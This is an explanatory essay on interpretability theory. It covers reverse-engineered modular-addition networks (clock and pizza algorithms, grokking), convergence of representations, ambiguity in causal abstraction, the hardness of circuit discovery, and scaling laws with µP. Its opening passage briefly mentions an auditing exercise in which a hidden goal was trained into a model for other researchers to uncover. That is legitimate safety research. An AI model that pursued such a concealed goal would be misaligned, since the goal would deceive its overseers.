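The same essay argues that the pragmatic approach doesn't leave room for understanding in the way its supporters expect. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources. If researchers must also beat less demanding methods on a test score, the surviving projects will be those that raised the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay advises researchers to choose between understanding and performance. Nanda's team would reply that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged other researchers to discover it.

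A commenter on the team's announcement objected to asking for benefits within ten years. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that being asked to might have put them off the problem. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and thinks part of the field should do it. But it suspects that too many people already choose such research because they enjoy it, so it argues that the next researcher to join should do directed work.

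Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that methods such as monitoring could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure of it beforehand. The first agreed that this might happen but called it getting lucky, and said that one sign of a scientific solution is that we would know in advance that it worked. They disagree about how much assurance we need. Partial tools can do a lot to lower the risk, but knowing that a system is safe before switching it on requires something closer to a theory.

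Evidence from 2026 has also weakened one of the team's reasons for giving up. The team listed superposition first among the obstacles to reverse engineering, ahead of others such as the errors of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's recent estimate for a newer model is far higher.

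Cammarata also trained improved versions of the image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them readable. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger one separate neurons respond to particular kinds. The smaller networks made coarser distinctions, whereas the theory of superposition would have led us to expect them to mix more unrelated things. Cammarata calls the improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood.

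Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds it. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Lillicrap and Kording had described learned knowledge as a pattern that is spread across the weights and remarkably hard to grasp. At least some of that knowledge now seems possible to understand, even though it is spread out.

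Even a readable description of a network may be too long to count as a theory. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that networks combine some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. Lillicrap and Kording said something similar about Go. If this is right, reverse engineering will keep producing good explanations of the main features but will never be complete.

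Other obstacles on the team's list don't depend on superposition. When researchers switch off one component of a model, others sometimes compensate, so the component looks less important than it was. Models that use tools and hold long conversations also spread a single decision over thousands of words, many of them picked partly at random. The team thinks ambitious work should have to show results on practical tasks, as other research does.

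## Can a trained network's whole computation be written down? The case of modular addition

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole trained network for modular addition, which is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Researchers usually choose a prime number for p.

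Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network has one layer, with four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions it had not trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is the grokking we described when discussing renormalisation.

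### Adding by turning round a circle

Suppose p is 7 and the numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly round a circle. To add 3 and 5, we start at 0, move three places, then move five more and stop at 1. The network does something similar with angles. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number, the frequency. Each possible answer c then gets a score:

score(c) = the sum over the chosen frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

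Each cosine is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 if it isn't, and the network picks the answer with the highest total. These are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the next-highest answers score 0.62. With frequencies 1 and 2, those scores become 2 and 0.40. Frequency 2 puts the numbers round the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so answers that are neighbours at one frequency are further apart at the other. Adding frequency 3 would give the right answer a score of 3 and every other answer a score of −0.5.

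A larger modulus makes a single frequency much less reliable, because neighbouring answers on the circle almost coincide. The network for modulus 113 uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer's 1, but −0.990 at frequency 35. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, so the network doesn't need the other 51 frequencies.

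To calculate the scores, the network has to combine the angles for a and b, using a standard identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

The products are the hard part, because a weighted sum can't multiply two inputs together. Attention can, because it multiplies information from one position by a factor that depends on the inputs. The last step, comparing a + b with each possible c, needs only another weighted sum.

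### Checking the formula against the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that almost everything in the network repeated regularly as a and b increased. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a repeating pattern into waves, and found that the vectors for the 113 numbers contained sizeable waves at only six frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these. The formula above, with a fitted coefficient for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

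The researchers then changed parts of the network to test whether it depended on these waves. For comparison, random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
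| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

This is an approximate, macro-level description, since five frequencies and five coefficients predict most of what 227,000 weights do. Some of the simplified versions did better than the original network, which suggests that the parts they left out were mostly noise. But to know where the network was most likely to go wrong, we'd need to know about the noise too.

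Four more networks with the same design, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks.

### What happens before the jump

Once the researchers knew which frequencies the final network used, they looked for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training questions without them.

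For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the final frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its performance on new questions hardly changed. That performance then jumped as the network lost its memorised answers. Training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and the wave method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

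The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later theory that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data. This successful prediction is better evidence for the theory than an explanation fitted afterwards would be. Nanda and colleagues' measurements depend on knowing the finished mechanism, and couldn't be used to predict when the network would suddenly generalise.

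Much of the method can be present in a network that appears to have learned nothing. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines ReLU networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that their accuracy was 0.40%. The researchers measured the timing of the waves in the weights and built idealised networks with the same timing, which reached 95.8% accuracy. They concluded that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present in the network. The incoming weights in this study were closer to square waves, which switch between two values, than to smooth waves.

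### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the "clock" and found a second method in very similar networks. They fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the inputs. The network could then only add the vectors for a and b, and had no easy way to multiply them.

The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. For all the pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The regions nearest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices. For one frequency, the score is

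|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, and the second is the clock's score. Modulo 7, the pairs (4, 4), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all add up to 1. At frequency 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, but the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The pizza's score is low when a and b are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

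Using several circles reduces the problem. When Zhong and colleagues limited a pizza network to one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, and with three circles it was right 91.4%. A clock network with three circles made no mistakes. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for only about 75%.

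They also trained networks with attention set between fixed and fully adjustable. Low settings generally produced pizzas, high settings generally produced clocks, and wider networks switched to clocks at a higher setting. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which the researchers left for future work. So even for this task, the well-known explanation covers a minority of the networks in their experiments.

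### The layer that nobody had explained

In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint gives the network the angle for half of a + b, but the score uses the full angle. Zhong and colleagues had tried every input and shown that the neurons double the angle, but not how they do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out for pizza networks with p = 59 in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, which shifts its wave to one side. Its outgoing weights follow a wave of the same frequency, shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Write θ for the angle of a + b and γ for the angle of c. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the neurons together add up something close to this integral:

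∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the clock's score multiplied by ⅔. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. If θ and γ are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons, starting at φ = 0, give 0.785, and 16 give 0.693. The real network has 512 neurons divided among four main frequencies, and its errors were between 3% and 5%.

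Yip and colleagues also proved upper limits on these errors without running the network on every input. The limits were 48% to 70%, far above the true errors but still informative.

The researchers also explained why the network's scores as a whole fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (98% of the variation against 86%), although its neurons seemed to use the pizza method. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score where the pizza method is weakest. The researchers repeated their analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's incoming weights had the same main frequency as its outgoing weights, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

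### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had proposed the standard behind these limits. If we understand a network, we should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than running it on every input. They tested this on an easier task, finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their transformers had attention but no layer of neurons like the one Yip and colleagues later explained. The networks put much more attention on larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to.

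There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. These are three of the 102 kinds of proof that the researchers tried, with averages over 151 networks:

| What the proof relies on | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Splitting the network into its separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also using what each path does | about 2 million | 70.2% |

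The second proof is shorter because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it must also be right on the ones that mix more numbers. The third proof also treats many of the smaller numbers alike, because the network gives them little attention.

Shorter proofs needed more understanding, and without it they usually guaranteed almost nothing. Even with that understanding, the guarantee fell from 95.3% to 70.2% because the explanation was only approximately true. Among networks with proofs of the same length, those that fitted the explanation more closely tended to have better guarantees. Researchers can therefore grade explanations without relying on how plausible they sound.

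The main obstacle was noise, the small errors left by each approximation. A proof has to cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way, even though they mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded the work, has since tried to develop similar estimates.

### Why training finds waves

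Knowing how a network adds doesn't explain why gradient descent arrived at that method. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, gave the first detailed explanation of this for a simplified network. Its neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU, and its starting weights are tiny. It trains on every pair of numbers, so there is no delay between memorising and generalising.

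At first all the neurons are nearly inactive, and they adjust separately, each becoming more useful for reducing the remaining error. A neuron's usefulness is a sum with one term per frequency. Each term is the product of the strengths of the neuron's weights at that frequency for a, for b and for the output. If a neuron splits its weights evenly between two equally useful frequencies, each strength falls to 1/√2 of what it would be with one frequency, and the sum falls to 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71, of its single-frequency value. Each neuron therefore settles on a single frequency.

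Some neurons then grow quickly, the loss drops, and their frequency disappears from the remaining error. The other neurons start learning the next frequency. The order depends on how strongly each frequency appears in the vectors that represent the numbers. In one experiment with p = 20, three frequencies had strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved also learned their strongest components first, but for modular addition the theory predicts the steps of an algorithm.

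Kunin and colleagues made simplifying assumptions, such as that a whole group of neurons starts to grow at once. In the most common setup, each number has its own on-off input, and all frequencies are equally strong. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that the random starting weights then determine which frequency each neuron learns. The frequencies compete within the neuron, and the one whose starting weights are largest and best aligned wins. Their ReLU networks for p = 23 had 512 neurons, which together covered all 11 frequencies. Like Yip and colleagues, they found that each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase.

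*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an earlier analysis assumed from the start that the weights could be described as waves, which was part of what it was meant to explain. The paper tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to longer sums and to any finite group. A group is a set of reversible operations that we can carry out one after another, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. Each group has its own equivalent of sines and cosines, and two-layer networks learn these one at a time.

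Such networks need many more neurons for longer sums. Squaring neurons can multiply two numbers, because xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], but the number of neurons needed roughly doubles with each extra number. By the researchers' formula, adding two numbers modulo 7 takes 18 neurons and adding ten takes 16,896. A recurrent network can add the numbers one at a time without getting wider, and a deep network can add them in pairs. Marchetti and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for both. They did not prove that training finds these weights, though they saw partial signs of this in recurrent networks.

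### What carries over to language models

Researchers now have most of an answer to all three questions we started with: what function the network computes, how it computes it, and why training led there. The task helped a good deal. Researchers knew the right function before they analyzed the network, and they could check every input. The task also has an exact symmetry, since increasing a by 1 and decreasing b by 1 never changes the answer. Sines and cosines naturally suit this symmetry because shifting a wave changes only its phase. Mathematicians had worked out the tools long before anyone trained the networks.

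There is no known formula for telling cats from dogs, and no symmetry that determines the answer. The same is true of most of what a language model does. Marchetti and colleagues hope to extend their theory towards language, first to operations that can't be undone, such as resetting a counter, and then to rules that nest inside one another, as grammatical rules do. The theory doesn't cover either yet.

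Kunin and colleagues and Marchetti and colleagues both cite studies that found similar waves, or Fourier features, in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. But finding a feature is much easier than explaining a whole computation. Pîslar and colleagues looked for the steps by which GPT-2 small adds three numbers and found no simple explanation that fit all the inputs.

As of late 2026, the small transformers for modular addition still seem to be the largest trained networks with an account this complete. Cammarata's improved image network is far less artificial, but the claim that it is understood rests on readable neurons rather than a formula that predicts its outputs.

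AI systems have produced an exact account of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, two AI agents separately translated the network's weights into Python without running the network, and their programs matched it even on board positions that can't occur in the game. However, the network had never been trained. GPT-6 Astra wrote its weights, setting only 4% of them, many to large round-number thresholds that switch fully on or off. Ordinary training sets nearly all the weights, mostly to small values.

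Even the best AI readers do worse on trained weights than on constructed ones. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra solved all 478 problems involving weights constructed by a program, including some that had been deliberately scrambled. As the problems got harder, its success rate stayed at 100% for constructed weights but fell to 84% for trained weights.

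## Is there one short description of a network, and can it be found?

"The Clock and the Pizza" showed that very similar networks can learn to add in different ways. If large networks differ as much, researchers will have to work out a new description for every model. Several descriptions might also fit a single network equally well, or a good description might exist but take too long to find.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

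*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on the same way of representing data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind what we perceive. A photograph and its caption both come from the same world, so a network trained on images and one trained on text should represent that world similarly.

To test this, the researchers gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They listed each item's nearest neighbours in each model's activation space and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike.

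Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for a certain family of networks in an idealised world where images and text both record every event without losing anything. These networks learn to measure the similarity of two things by how often they occur together compared with chance. For example, if two colours each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, they occur together four times as often as expected by chance. Their similarity is the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln 4 or about 1.39, plus a constant, whether the network learned from pixels or words.

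Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed ones gave better agreement. The highest score in the main comparison was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that two lists of ten neighbours shared 1.6 on average. Two unrelated lists drawn from 1,024 items would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the result depends on how we measure similarity. Many measures compare whole sets of activations, and these give wider models higher scores even when the activations are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then recalculated the best score many times.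 If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below 0.5, a real score of 0.6 is corrected to (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and checked how strongly similarity still rose with the language model's ability.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (compares all similarities at once) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
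| Procrustes distance (compares overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that their comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour test is local and also ignores exact distances, which the global tests use. The paper therefore introduces a global test that ignores exact distances too. For each model, the test connects all 1,024 items in the tree with the shortest total link length, then counts how many links two models share. Scores on this test rose with model ability much as the neighbour scores did, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

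You and colleagues then required the models to agree on the lengths of shared links or the distances between shared neighbours. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's value to 0.39, scores fell to 35–39% of their original level. At a stricter setting, they fell below 6%. Stricter tests always lower scores, but the tendency of better models to agree more also weakened. So large models seem increasingly to agree on which things are related, but much less on how closely.

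*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence beyond these pairs, in networks that learn to predict an environment, although architecture limits it. Separately trained diffusion models can also turn the same random noise into nearly identical images, which shows that they compute similar functions. But networks can compute the same function by different steps. They can also share representations and still use different steps, as clock and pizza networks do when they both arrange numbers in circles but compute with them differently. A theory might therefore be able to give one description of how concepts relate to one another in many models, and still need a separate account of what each model does with them.

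### Several descriptions of one network

Our first exclusive-or network outputs h₁ − 2h₂. We described it as counting the inputs that are on and correcting the count when both are on. The count is h₁, and h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are on.

However, h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one input is on, and the output also equals (h₁ − h₂) − h₂. So we could just as well say that the network computes "at least one is on" and subtracts "both are on". When we swap h₁ or h₂ between runs, the results always match the first description. They also always match the second when we swap either h₁ − h₂ or h₂ and keep the other fixed. So we can't use causal abstraction to decide which description is right.

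This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because we can convert either description into the other with one subtraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a more serious case, in which Méloux and colleagues had shown earlier that year that many incompatible algorithms can pass the test on the same small network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Researchers who looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it had the same problem, because many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour and each had several interpretations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can also get different circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis.

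An obvious remedy is to prefer the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy example to show that "smallest" can mean several things. Six components compute the following values from two on-off inputs, and the network outputs the exclusive-or of all six:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂
- v₆ = 0

Most of the network's six components cancel out, so the output is always x₂. Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 give the same output as the whole network. One is {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Removing any single component from it changes the output, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't. Another is {v₂, v₄}, which we can't shorten, although v₁ alone would also work. Five of the 16 sets can't be shortened by removing any number of components, and {v₁} is the smallest of these. If the network had two more copies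 of v₁, they would cancel each other out, and three circuits would tie for the smallest. The smallest circuit also doesn't show that the other five components are active and cancel out, which would matter if someone changed one of them.

### How any algorithm can fit

Causal abstraction requires a translation from activations to the variables of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any reversible translation, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it.

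We can see why with a network whose first layer only copies two on-off inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

Suppose someone claims that the first layer computes V, which is 1 when both inputs are on, and that the network then outputs 1 if at least one input is on and V is 0. This algorithm computes exclusive-or correctly, but the network doesn't use it. We can still make the algorithm pass as a description of the network by translating each pair of activations into V and a label for the original input.

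| V | Label | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | B | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | C | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | D | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | A | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 1 | B | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 1 | C | (4, 4) | 0 |
| 0 | D | (3, 2) | 1 |

The first four rows come from real inputs. The other four arise only when we swap V. If we run the network on (0, 1) and give it the V from (1, 1), we get V = 1 with label B, for which the algorithm predicts an output of 0. No real input produces this combination, so we can translate it back into any unused activations. We choose (2, 2) because the network outputs 0 for them. Every swap now gives the predicted result, but only because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the table.

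The general proof does this layer by layer. It requires that different inputs produce different activations, so that the translation can identify the input. For each possible output, every layer must also have some activations that lead to it. Finally, the proof assumes that we can list the possible inputs (as we can for text), that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

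Sutter and colleagues then showed that gradient descent can learn such translations, even for networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, says that Kristi gave something away, and stops before naming the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, the order of the names. The researchers used a reversible neural network as the translation and matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million random weights. Without training, none of these models can identify Juana as the recipient.

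Restricting the translation makes the test informative again. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's performance. But a linear translation is a good choice only if networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store some that way. Linearity is therefore a reasonable assumption for language models, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since both of our descriptions of the exclusive-or network are linear.

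We can also test the translation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible translation did badly, which suggests it had partly memorised the names. A third option is to count the translation as part of the explanation and prefer the shortest total, as Gauderis and colleagues' proposal would suggest. We would then reject our eight-row table, because it is longer than the network it is meant to explain. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a better match, so researchers still have to choose.

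### Why the search can be hard

Even if we agreed on what counts as the best description, finding it might take too long. Computer scientists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.

In 3-SAT, we have a list of conditions such as "x or not-y or z" and want on-off values that satisfy all of them. We can check a proposed answer quickly, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give us polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has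 such an algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP, such as 3-SAT, is called NP-complete.

Verifying a ReLU network means finding out whether any input in an allowed range produces an unsafe output. This is NP-complete because we can write any 3-SAT problem as a network. We let every variable range from 0 to 1 and use two kinds of term:

condition "x or not-y or z": 1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z)
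variable x: ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Neither term can exceed 1. When the variables are all 0 or 1, the first term equals 1 only if its condition holds. The second equals 1 only if x is 0 or 1. If we add up these terms for m conditions and n variables, the output can reach m + n only if some assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies every condition. A fast way to verify all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification is also in NP, because once we know which neurons are active, the network becomes linear and we can quickly check whether a suitable input exists.

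Finding circuits is hard for similar reasons. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets, so we can't try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many basic questions about circuits are intractable even for plain layered networks, and that many remain so if we accept approximate answers. The proofs turn problems known to be hard, such as finding a large group of points that are all linked to one another, into questions about networks.

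These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network, including networks designed to encode logic puzzles, but training may rarely produce such networks. Nanda and colleagues, for example, found the method that their modular addition network used. Less ambitious goals are also easier. With 1,000 components, Adolfi and colleagues' method needs only about ten checks to find a circuit with at least one component it can't do without. Hadad and colleagues' method may need around a million to find a circuit from which we can't remove any single component.

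If we want a guarantee for every input in a range, each check is a verification problem. Hadad and colleagues join the full network to a copy of the circuit, then use an existing verification program to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set amount. They obtained guaranteed circuits for several standard vision models, whereas tiny changes to the input could break circuits chosen by sampling. These results are encouraging, but the networks were small, and nobody has shown that language models avoid the hard cases.

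The proofs of NP-hardness still stand, and they rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, which was still unproven in early December 2026. But many proofs of stronger hardness claims have lost their support because they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The refutations don't make these problems easy, because an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be faster than exponential but would still need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

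### Does striking behaviour always have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture is about whether explanations exist, not how to find them. It concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange the strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit's behaviour counts as striking if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

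For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ such inputs, or about a million. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each output would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit does produce none, we would suspect that something in its structure is responsible.

The conjecture is a precise version of this suspicion. It holds if there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a piece of advice whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit. For every circuit with the striking behaviour, some advice must make the checker accept, but for at least 99% of random circuits, none may. The advice only has to identify structure that random circuits almost never have, so it needn't prove that the behaviour occurs.

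To extend the idea to neural networks, we need to know what a network would do by chance. Very wide random networks are a promising model of this, because their outputs are nearly independent when the activation function averages to zero over a bell curve. ReLU meets this condition only after we subtract its average.

If the conjecture is true, behaviour this unlikely always has an explanation that an algorithm can check, but the explanation could be far longer than the circuit, and perhaps nobody could find it. If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in extremely unlikely ways without any explanation of this kind, so no method could be guaranteed to explain every circuit. Trained networks might still all have explanations, because gradient descent produces the networks step by step. We shouldn't expect a disproof soon, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P were equal to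 NP, the checker could test for the behaviour directly, without the advice, and the conjecture would be true.

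## What has theory been good for, in engineering and in safety?

Engineers have built every large language model so far without a theory of what networks compute, so we evidently don't need one to make neural networks work. We might still need theory to build them without wasting money, or to know whether they are safe. Theory has already saved engineers money, but most of its hoped-for uses in safety have not yet been realized.

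### Scaling laws

As engineers train larger networks of the same kind on more data, the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. If C is the compute, meaning the total arithmetic that training takes, the law has the form

loss = A × C^(−0.05)

The constant A depends on the kind of network and the data. The exponent varies too, but 0.05 is close to what OpenAI researchers measured for language models in 2020. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute.

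Suppose a small training run ends with a loss of 4, and loss is expected to fall by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. Runs with 10 and 100 times the compute should then reach losses of 3.57 and 3.18. If they do, engineers can predict a loss of 2.52 for a run with 10,000 times the compute of the first, before paying for it.

This macro-level law is very useful, but engineers found it by training networks and fitting a line to the results, not by deriving it from a theory. Theorists have since proposed explanations based on the dimension of the data, on superposition and on power laws in the structure of tasks. According to Simon and colleagues, none of these can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. Such a prediction would be valuable because a small change in the exponent greatly changes the compute needed. Halving the loss takes about a million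 times the compute if the exponent is 0.05, but about 100,000 times if it is 0.06.

### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Theory deserves more credit for the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, a set of rules for setting a network's starting weights and learning rates according to its width. Engineers normally find a good learning rate by trying several, which is far too expensive for the largest models. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one, but the best learning rate usually changes with width.

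Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, show why with a linear network that has one input, n hidden neurons and one output. Call the incoming weight of each neuron uᵢ and the outgoing weight vᵢ. For an input of 1, the output is the sum of all the products uᵢvᵢ. In the standard setup, the incoming weights start at a size of about 1 and the outgoing ones at about 1/√n. If the output is 1 too low, a step of gradient descent adds ηvᵢ to each uᵢ and ηuᵢ to each vᵢ. Apart from a much smaller term, the output rises by

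η × (the sum of uᵢ² + the sum of vᵢ²) ≈ η × (n + 1)

To raise the output by 1, we need a learning rate of about 0.01 with 100 neurons but 0.0001 with 10,000. If we used 0.01 for the wider network, its output would rise by about 100.

We could simply divide the learning rate by n. That stops the overshooting, but the incoming weights then hardly move and the network becomes lazy. In µP, the outgoing weights instead start at a size of about 1/n, and we multiply the learning rate by n for the incoming weights and divide it by n for the outgoing ones. The rise in the output becomes

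η × (n × the sum of vᵢ² + the sum of uᵢ² / n) ≈ η × (1 + 1)

A learning rate of 0.5 now suits both networks, and the incoming weights change by a useful amount at any width.

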